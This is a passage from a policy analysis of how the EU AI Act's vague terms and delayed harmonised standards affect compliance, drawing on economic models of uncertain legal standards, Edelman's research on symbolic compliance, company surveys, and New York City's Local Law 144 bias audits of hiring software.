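The European Commission starts the process by sending the standards bodies a request, which they can refuse. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request for the AI Act and gave the work to their joint committee, JTC 21. Experts join through their national standards bodies and draft the text in working groups. Seven Commission officials were registered with the committee as observers and advisers, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The officials explain the law and warn of problems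 but do not write the text or vote. Outsiders can then comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote afterwards.

The Commission then assesses the finished standard. It has chosen to use its own staff for this instead of the outside consultants it has used for other laws. In a rehearsal in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

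Their checklist includes three criteria that are difficult to reconcile: a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should give reproducible results, and it should avoid interpreting the legal requirements. A committee can prescribe how to calculate the margin of error for each group of patients without interpreting the law. But if it adds that 8 points is too much, it has in effect decided what "sufficiently" means.

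If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

An authority can rebut the presumption, which also has other limits. Each standard must contain an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, and a provider gets no presumption for anything missing from that list. The European Commission's request for standards also leaves out Article 6, so even a complete set of standards would not determine whether software that summarises CVs is high-risk.

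Other laws continue to apply. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice heard an Irish builder's claim over crushed stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. It ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. It also ruled that the presumption attached to the standard did not determine whether the stone was of adequate quality under Irish sales law. By similar reasoning, a vendor of hiring systems could follow every harmonised standard and still lose a discrimination case.

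When a standard is missing, some manufacturers lose legal certainty and may also lose the option to assess their own products. Certain product laws let a company do this, without an outside body, if it follows harmonised standards. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a maker of a high-risk product can use that option only if harmonised standards, or substitutes written by the Commission, also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 does not meet this condition because it covers quality management, which is a separate duty of the provider.

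### Three years of delay

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties |
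| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 28 February 2027 | The revised request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for hiring tools and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

A JTC 21 presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives the revised deadline for the standards as August 2026, but the European Commission's decision specifies 31 August 2025. That date left the committee less than ten weeks to finish work that was already late, and the committee missed this deadline too.

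The other disagreement is over when the Digital Omnibus, the popular name for Regulation 2026/1744, was adopted. The European Parliament's research service gives the date as 29 May 2026. According to the official text, Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council made its decision on 29 June, and the final act is dated 8 July. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

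JTC 21's presentation gives three reasons for the delay: the subject is new and technically complex, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The last two are partly a result of the committee's openness. Participants from more than 20 countries, including small firms and consumer groups, will take longer to agree than a dozen engineers from the same industry.

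In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC gave up some of that openness for speed. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still see each draft, and the public enquiry would go ahead. But if the result was positive, the bodies would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. So even if a critic pointed out a real flaw, companies might still get a presumption of conformity from the flawed version while the committee worked on a better one. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary.

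In October 2026, the Commission made a broader proposal to speed up standard-setting. Shorter procedures can reduce the time drafts spend waiting for comments and votes, but they are less likely to help where experts disagree about substance, such as how large an error to tolerate.

The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring by 16 months from August 2026, and those for regulated products by 12 months from August 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. This criticism has some merit for the vague terms, because legislators amended Articles 6 and 10 but left all five phrases in the first table unchanged.

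They also set the new dates without making them depend on the standards. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. If a draft entered its enquiry in January 2027 and progressed at the same pace, the Commission would cite it only after the hiring duties had begun. This estimate is based on just one standard, and later ones may move faster. The request expires in February 2027, so the Commission may have to renew it before the work is finished.

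If the standards are late again, the European Commission can write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so and could fill gaps with guidance. Companies that followed the guidance would know the Commission's view but would not get the presumption.

If a vendor lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, the European Union lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it makes a "significant change" to the design. This gives a hiring vendor a reason to release its product before 2 December 2027, and perhaps to put off improvements afterwards. The vendor may also have to argue about whether retraining a model on new applicants is a significant change to its design.

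### Should a private committee decide?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose documents can determine what a public law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and that the Commission should make the process as open as its own expert groups. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and it wanted consultants to reveal their clients.

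Outsiders cannot easily check the claim about dominance. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on whom the committee's members represent. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and a code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but it is weaker because outsiders don't know how many members answered or whether the independents included consultants with corporate clients.

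Civil society has a real presence in standardisation. The EU helps fund four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, and all four follow the AI work. The small-business group chairs the working group on risk management and quality management. The consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, and the trade unions' confederation €366,000, for work on all kinds of standards. These sums pay for some expert time, but a large technology company could easily spend as much on AI standards alone.

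The European Commission also defended the role of industry, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the specifications. This argument has considerable merit, because few members of parliament could write a reproducible test for a neural network, and a committee without engineers might produce requirements that nobody could meet. The Commission's own review and the right of Parliament and member states to object are further safeguards.

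In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose any standard it has cited, which should now include EN 18286. But it maintains that drafts, agendas and minutes are different, because they have no legal effect and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted in her letter of 30 April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not ruled on such working documents. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally demand of the standards bodies.

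The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use its means to make them more open, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission can only encourage CEN and CENELEC to be more open.

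The case for expert drafting is strongest on technical questions. Statisticians on a committee are the right people to explain how to calculate a margin of error for 50 patients, but they have no special authority to decide whether a minority should accept a margin of 8 points so that a product can reach the market sooner. A patients' group can raise that question in the public enquiry, but under the emergency procedure of October 2025, the committee may not deal with its comment until the next version.

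## How do organisations act when they cannot tell what the law requires?

A vendor of hiring software has to decide how much to spend on testing years before a court explains what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled this kind of decision for profit-maximising companies. They found that uncertainty can lead a company to do more or less than the law requires, depending on the penalty and the chance of having to pay it.

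Their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields, and they measure how much risk it creates. For the vendor it is easier to turn the model round and measure effort. The vendor spends an amount x on testing, and a regulator later decides that the law required an amount T. With probability q, the regulator investigates. If it finds that x was less than T, the vendor pays a fixed penalty S. The vendor chooses the x that minimises its expected cost:

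cost = x + q × S × P(T > x)

P(T > x) is the probability that the vendor has spent too little.

Suppose the penalty is €100,000 and everyone knows that the law requires €40,000 of testing. A vendor that spends €40,000 has no further costs. A vendor that spends nothing loses €100,000 if an investigation is certain, and €50,000 on average if the chance is one in two. Spending only part of the €40,000 costs money without avoiding the penalty. The vendor therefore spends €40,000 in both cases.

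Now suppose the law is vague, and T is equally likely to be any amount from €20,000 to €60,000. The average requirement is still €40,000, but the vendor behaves very differently. Amounts in the table are in thousands of euros.

| Vendor spends | Chance that this is too little | Expected cost if q = 1 | Expected cost if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 50 = **50** |
| 20 | 100% | 20 + 100 = 120 | 20 + 50 = 70 |
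| 40 | 50% | 40 + 50 = 90 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| 60 | 0% | 60 + 0 = **60** | 60 + 0 = 60 |

If an investigation is certain, the vendor spends €60,000, which is 50% more than the average requirement. If the chance of investigation is 50%, it spends nothing. The first €20,000 gives no protection because the requirement is certain to be higher. After that, each extra €1,000 lowers the expected penalty by €2,500 if an investigation is certain and by €1,250 if the chance is 50%. So a vendor that has already spent €20,000 should continue to €60,000 in either case, but a vendor that has spent nothing and faces a 50% chance of investigation does better not to start.

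A company that ignores a vague rule might ignore a clear one too. In this example, the vendor obeys the clear rule if the chance of an investigation is above 40 per cent, and the vague one only if it is above 60 per cent. Clearer wording would therefore make the vendor comply if the chance is between those figures, but not if it is below 40 per cent.

A regulator can help without naming an exact figure. If guidance narrowed the range to between €35,000 and €45,000, the vendor would spend €45,000 at both levels of enforcement. Raising the penalty works less well. With a 50% chance of investigation, any penalty above €120,000 makes the vendor act, but the vendor then spends €60,000, and no fixed penalty in this example makes it spend €40,000.

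Other assumptions change the result. If the penalty starts near zero for a slight shortfall and rises only with the extra harm, Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty leads companies to do too little, never too much. Companies that must pay for the full harm do more if they dislike risk. A founder whose firm could not survive a €100,000 penalty might well spend €60,000 to avoid a one in two chance of it.

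### Surpluses and gaps

Spending €60,000 on a €40,000 problem resembles what Bovens calls an accountability excess, where mechanisms pile up until they do more harm than good, and spending nothing resembles a deficit, where mechanisms are missing. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) uses the terms "surpluses" and "gaps", and attributes both to the number of people involved. When many people build a system, each may feel that preventing harm is somebody else's job, and when many forums judge it, each brings its own expectations and criteria. In Calfee and Craswell's model, vagueness can produce similar results with only one company and one regulator.

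The comparison is loose because the model treats effort as a single quantity. A real vendor might answer overlapping questionnaires from six customers about the same tool and still have no one assigned to answer rejected applicants. Its total spending would not show that it puts too much effort into one task and too little into the other.

Outsiders also struggle to tell when a company is doing too much. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, complain that the debate about deficits and overloads in public bodies is "impressionistic and event-driven" because nobody has a good way to measure them. Companies' complaints about AI rules deserve the same caution. A compliance bill of €200,000 is excessive only if it outweighs the harm it prevents, and the companies that quote such figures seldom estimate that harm.

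### When paperwork comes to define compliance

A company gets no reward for going far beyond what the law requires. Baker and Raskolnikov use this in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them. If an investigation were certain, the vendor in the example would prefer a known requirement of €50,000 to a vague one that averages €40,000 but leads it to spend €60,000.

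In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), Baker and Raskolnikov also expect regulators with limited resources to concentrate on the worst violations. This is sensible, but it can reward appearances if regulators judge the worst violators by what is easy to see. Suppose the regulator investigates every vendor that has no written AI policy and a quarter of those that have one. Writing the policy costs €20,000, and the rest of the example stays the same. A vendor with no policy expects to lose €100,000. One that does everything the law could possibly require spends €60,000. One that only writes the policy has an expected cost of €45,000, the lowest of the three, even though it would almost certainly fail an investigation.

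Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist, studied what happens when many organisations respond to a vague law with policies and procedures. Her main case was employment discrimination. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. According to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, employers therefore had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance.

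Many employers responded by setting up formal procedures. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) reports that the number of grievance procedures for non-union employees rose exponentially between 1964 and 1983. Edelman compares this with Westin and Feliu's study of 64 organisations. About a third of companies with at least 100 employees had a formal complaint procedure for non-union employees in 1984, compared with 10–15 per cent in 1979.

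These procedures later became evidence in court. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges tended to infer from the mere presence of a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy that the employer had not discriminated, and that judges deferred in this way more over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power, or when the legal theory required a ruling on features of an organisation that nobody could observe directly.

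*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) brings together the argument for legal endogeneity, the idea that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Lawyers and personnel managers advise employers on what a vague law probably demands. Employers adopt the recommended procedures and copy one another, and managers reinterpret the law's aims in business terms. When a dispute reaches court, the judge sees a procedure that every respectable employer has and takes it as a sign of compliance.

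The same could happen with human oversight of hiring software. Consultants might recommend a written policy that names a recruiter to review rejections, and within a few years most large employers might have one. Auditors would start asking for it, and regulators might eventually accept it as proof of "effective" oversight. None of them would need to check whether the recruiter ever overturns a rejection. Applicants would struggle to object because they have little power and cannot see the employer's internal processes.

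Harmonised standards also turn vague law into procedures, partly with the help of the companies concerned. But the European Commission reviews the text of a standard before giving it a presumption of conformity, while no public body reviews a habit that spreads from one personnel department to the next. Even so, an official who checks only whether a provider has all the documents a standard lists could repeat the judges' mistake.

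The evidence for Edelman's theory is strong on how procedures spread and how judges treated them, but it is also consistent with a more charitable interpretation. A grievance procedure can be a real improvement, and judges may have relied on these procedures more because they got better. Published opinions also cover only some disputes, since many people never sue and many lawsuits settle. The sample ends in 1999, before employers began to use machine learning for hiring.

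*Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to software. The workshop, held in Virginia in November 2024 and funded by the US National Science Foundation, brought together 78 people from government, universities and industry. According to the report, many organisations practise "symbolic compliance", in which their conduct doesn't necessarily match their public claims or audit reports. As other organisations copy the symbols of compliance, having those symbols gradually comes to count as accountability.

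According to the report, ignorance is to blame as well as calculation. Many developers do not know about their legal duties or find them confusing, and companies often leave compliance to their lawyers alone. Translating law into code is also difficult because, although people can argue in court about what a law means, no "code court" decides whether a program implements it correctly.

The report is suggestive evidence at best. Note-takers recorded what people said in each session and the authors added references afterwards, but they didn't count how many organisations fake their compliance. The report also isn't a fully independent test of Edelman's theory, because it cites her book and one of the report's authors, Catherine Albiston, also worked on the study of judges' opinions.

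### What companies report

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, give one of the more detailed accounts of how companies are dealing with the AI Act. They interviewed 23 organisations with 5 to about 4,000 employees, in fields from medicine and finance to defence. The organisations included the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing.

Several companies had trouble finding out which rules applied to them. A healthcare provider knew that its imaging tools were medical devices but was less sure of their legal status once it added language processing. A legal technology start-up struggled to reconcile the logging the Act requires with lawyers' duty of secrecy, which differs between countries. Suppliers of engineering simulations did not know whether their software would become high-risk if customers began using it to control operations as well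 as design products.

Others knew which rules applied but not how to prove compliance. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of validating the system's performance would be acceptable. Companies were particularly unsure what evidence they would need on bias and robustness.

The interviewed companies expected costs that were substantial for small firms. Some expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 per cent of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company estimated more than €200,000 for certification, and legal technology companies put their annual costs at €200,000 to €300,000. Most of the interviewed companies thought the original deadline of August 2026 was impractical, and estimated that complying with a single standard typically takes 12 months. The OECD's *Making digital regulation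 work*, a summary of the same study, gives a range of 6 to 12 months.

Both responses in Calfee and Craswell's model appear in these interviews. Early-stage start-ups tended to delay compliance because they had little money and no clear guidance. Kilian and colleagues, however, expect companies without high-risk systems to follow the high-risk standards anyway, as a precaution for themselves and their customers. Some companies considered launching in another country first, an option the model leaves out. Healthcare providers said that conflicting rules already made the United States more attractive for a first launch.

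Some companies face more uncertainty than others. Only a small fraction of the companies interviewed took an active part in writing standards. A company with an employee on the committee can see which way a draft is going and narrow down the likely requirement, while a start-up without one has to plan for the whole range of possible requirements.

The authors have interests in the outcome. Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI industry association and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Dominik Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Linda Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. They disclose these positions on the paper's first page. An industry association and an investor in start-ups have reason to stress the burden of regulation, and a testing company benefits when others find compliance difficult. That doesn't make the interviews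 wrong, but the cost figures are companies' own estimates, and the paper recommends postponing deadlines, as the industry wanted.

*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, from later in 2025, found a similar mixture of approval and worry in 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The people consulted broadly supported the Act's aims but had concerns about putting it into practice, and human oversight came up repeatedly.

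Surveys cover more companies in less depth. Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) covers Germany and, according to Tech Monitor, included 500 managers who work with AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms 'unclear on AI obligations'* (2025) reports a survey by the law firm Arthur Cox. Vienna.at reported on an Austrian survey by the data company CRIF, the consultancy EY and the conference organiser Business Circle, and Poland Insight's *EY* (2026) describes another EY survey of Polish companies. The advisory firm Vision Compliance (2026) assessed its own clients. *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) assesses 50 European AI companies using only their websites and other public information.

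| Source | Companies covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2024 | German companies | 48.6% had not seriously begun to prepare; 26.2% had |
| Law Society of Ireland, June 2025 | Irish companies | 25% were unclear about their obligations |
| Vienna.at, 2025 | Companies in Austria that use AI | 64% had done little or nothing; 73% saw a high or very high need to change their systems |
| Poland Insight, February 2026 | Medium and large Polish companies | Over 70% were taking action, 13 points more than a year earlier |
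| Vision Compliance, April 2026 | The firm's own clients | 78% had taken no meaningful steps |
| *EU AI Act Readiness*, April 2026 | 50 European AI companies | 96% had no public position on the Act |

These percentages measure different things. A Polish company that has held one training session may count as "taking action", while an adviser could reasonably deny that this is a "meaningful" step. Most of the organisations behind the surveys also sell legal, consulting or data services to companies that need to prepare, so they stand to gain from alarming results. Vision Compliance's figure is an especially weak guide to other companies, since firms that hire a compliance adviser may do so because they are behind.

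The screening of 50 companies is also a poor measure of readiness, because a company can prepare thoroughly without publishing a position on the Act. The same study classified 74 per cent of the companies as high-risk, but Kilian and colleagues cite an assumption that only 10 to 20 per cent of AI companies in the EU make high-risk systems. Either the sample was unusual or at least one of these figures is very inaccurate.

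Managers' opinions are not very reliable either. In Deloitte's survey, 35.7 per cent of companies felt well prepared, which is more than the share that had begun preparing. Some may have had little to prepare because they used AI only for harmless tasks, but others were probably guessing. In the same survey, 39 per cent expected the Act to bring more legal certainty and about 35 per cent disagreed.

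The surveys also predate the EU's postponement of the high-risk duties in July 2026. The postponement gave companies that had done nothing by April at least another year. By contrast, the growth-stage start-ups that Kilian and colleagues describe had been aligning with expected standards since mid-2023. If legislators reward delay in this way, more companies may wait next time, even if the requirements are clear.

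None of the headline figures shows that vague wording caused the inaction. A company may do nothing because it can't tell what the Act requires, because the deadline is far away, or because it doubts that anyone will check. In the numerical example, clearer wording makes an inactive vendor comply only if the chance of an investigation is between 40 and 60 per cent. New York City's audit rule for hiring software is much more specific than the Act, so employers' response to it gives some idea of what they do when vague wording is less of an excuse.

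### Are organisations unable to act?

Some organisations prepare for the Act despite incomplete standards and vague terms. Kowald and colleagues concluded that these problems leave organisations unable to set up sufficient accountability mechanisms, but taken literally, "unable" is too strong. Some start-ups began to prepare before the Act became law. Established medical companies told Kilian and colleagues that they were fairly confident of meeting the deadline because they already worked under strict rules. Organisations in general can hardly be unable to act if more than 70 per cent of medium and large companies in Poland are taking some action.

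Companies in other fields routinely cope with unclear law. Albiston and colleagues give the example of payroll tax software, whose makers face ambiguous and constantly changing rules in many jurisdictions. They rely on tax experts to work out how the program should apply the law. Engineers cannot always predict what a self-driving car will do, however, and an expert in traffic law can't solve that problem for them.

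*Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* (Muchmore, 2016) makes a related distinction between uncertainty about the law, about the facts, and about how the law applies to the facts. Muchmore argues that uncertainty about the facts is so common in daily life that legal uncertainty is less of a problem than people usually think. If a regulator announced that hiring software may wrongly reject no more than 5 per cent of suitable applicants, a vendor would know exactly what the law required but would still have to find out how many of the people its software rejected were suitable.

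Muchmore's point only partly removes the difficulty. A company can usually take some reasonable step under a vague law, such as keeping test records or appointing someone to handle complaints, but it often can't know whether it has done enough. The manufacturer that had documented its development process could not tell whether an authority would accept its evidence. Kowald and colleagues' claim is more convincing if it means that organisations cannot be sure their mechanisms are sufficient.

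Data protection law also began with open-ended duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, organisations must process personal data according to principles such as fairness and data minimisation. They must also "be able to demonstrate compliance", a duty that Novelli and colleagues cite as an example of how broadly European law uses accountability. These duties do not specify how much data a company may process.

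Many organisations built controls anyway. Companies in Kilian and colleagues' study counted their GDPR work among their preparations for the AI Act, and a healthcare provider said its existing data governance made the transition easier. At the American workshop, participants reported that large companies had set up privacy teams and built their own compliance tools. This is good evidence that a vague duty can lead organisations to invest in compliance.

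The same workshop report contains the best evidence for the other side. Building such tools is expensive, and according to the report smaller companies "simply ignore compliance requirements". This claim is surely too broad, and it rests on discussion rather than a survey. But it matches what Kilian and colleagues heard from small firms, especially those in fields such as education that had little earlier experience of regulation.

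The comparison has two weaknesses. The GDPR replaced a European directive from 1995, so companies and regulators had two decades of practice with similar ideas, whereas many AI providers have no such experience. Having controls also does not guarantee that people are protected. Austria's employment service was subject to the GDPR and still introduced AMAS, which the data protection authority later prohibited.

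The evidence supports a division by size and experience. Large companies and those from regulated industries can afford to interpret a vague law and defend their interpretation later. A small company new to regulation is more likely to wait or to copy someone else's policy, and clearer wording would only partly help it. A vendor with €30,000 to spend on testing can't meet a requirement that costs €40,000, however precisely the regulator states it. Workshop participants therefore wanted better and more widely available compliance tools for both regulators and developers, though they admitted that no one knows what those tools should look like.

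## What happened when New York City required one kind of audit for hiring software?

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes a specific duty, which the AI Act rarely does. Employers that use certain hiring software must have an independent auditor calculate a prescribed ratio every year and must publish the result. The law dates from 2021 and took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city didn't start enforcing it until 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

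The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains employers' duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and it must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. It doesn't have to offer them a human reviewer unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

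### Which tools need an audit?

The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Wright and colleagues knew of no product that replaced human judgement completely, so in practice the law's reach depended on the words "substantially assist". In April 2023, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) adopted a final rule that limits the phrase to three situations:

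- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The rule narrowed the law in some respects, but according to the law firm Proskauer, it defined machine learning and similar techniques more broadly than an earlier draft had.

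Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 40 per cent of the weight in its decision, and an interview and references 30 per cent each. The second gives each of the three a third of the weight, so it doesn't need an audit as long as the score never overrules the other two. Either employer would need an audit if it used the score alone to decide whom to interview, because screening counts as an employment decision. Applicants cannot see the weights, and they have no formal way to challenge an employer's view that the law does not apply.

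The city replaced a vague phrase with fairly precise tests, but the tests depend on facts that the employer controls. An employer that wants to avoid an audit now knows how far to reduce the weight it gives the score.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, examined 46 public comments from January 2023 on the draft rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" criterion, warning that employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did.

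The law also does not apply before someone applies for a specific position. An employer can use unaudited software to search a database of CVs and decide whom to invite to apply, even if the software rarely suggests women.

### What does the audit measure?

The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its candidates whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

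impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, their selection rates are 30 and 50 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The auditor repeats this for categories of race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex, such as Black women.

Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths guideline, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The guideline is a rule of thumb, and an employer with a higher ratio can still lose a lawsuit. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met its duty under this law and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

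Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for women based on interviews is 0.25.

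The law requires the audit to cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. If an employer had done this audit on the software Derek Mobley complains about, the results would have had some bearing on his claim of racial discrimination, but not on his claims about his age or his anxiety and depression.

An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool finds good employees. Software that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. An audit based on these ratios therefore leaves most of the design stage unexamined. The ratio doesn't compare error rates between groups either, and those can differ even when selection rates are equal.

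Another gap is that the department's guidance lets an employer rely on an audit for one year and does not mention updates to the tool. If a vendor retrained its model a month after the audit, the figures applicants see could describe the old version for the next eleven months.

The rules also leave much of the work to the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors or standards bodies must still decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

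### How many employers published one?

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. Wright and colleagues had drawn the sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of, for example, warehouse staff. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

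Researchers found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders find no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the law applies. Their study therefore cannot show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. They list seven reasons why a document may be missing, and the second column of the table applies the law's requirements to each.

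| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
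| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It put the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Twenty-six employers completed the researchers' survey, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. If fewer employers used the tools, there would be fewer audits without anyone breaking the law. Discrimination would not necessarily fall, since the law does not require audits of the recruiters who make the decisions instead.

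Some employers had a financial reason to keep an audit private. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, while a federal discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in such a case. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The two studies are companion projects, so they aren't fully independent. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that published an audit with ratios below 0.8 and removed it before their search began, but they could not find out why.

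### What was in the published audits?

The audits that employers did publish looked favourable. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would have ratios below 0.8. Selective publication could explain the difference, but so could errors in the auditors' impressions or the published figures.

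A later and larger study seems to contradict this. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

The two results measure different things. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being low, about half of these reports would include at least one low ratio. Real ratios are not independent, but the calculation shows that most ratios can look good while half of the audits contain a warning sign. Some warning signs will also be due to chance, especially in small groups.

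Gerchick and colleagues found that missing information was a bigger problem, as 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 of 150, or 27 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the women's rate would be 60 per cent, which is higher than the men's 50 per cent.

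Under such extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28 per cent if the applicants whose race or sex is unknown have the same mix of race and sex as the others. Gerchick and colleagues consider the extreme case unlikely but use it to show how little readers can conclude from some of the published ratios.

The rules themselves permit other gaps. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders from the results. They may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit containing none of its own data. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. In one such audit, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with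 a random number function, so the impact ratios provided no evidence about the tool.

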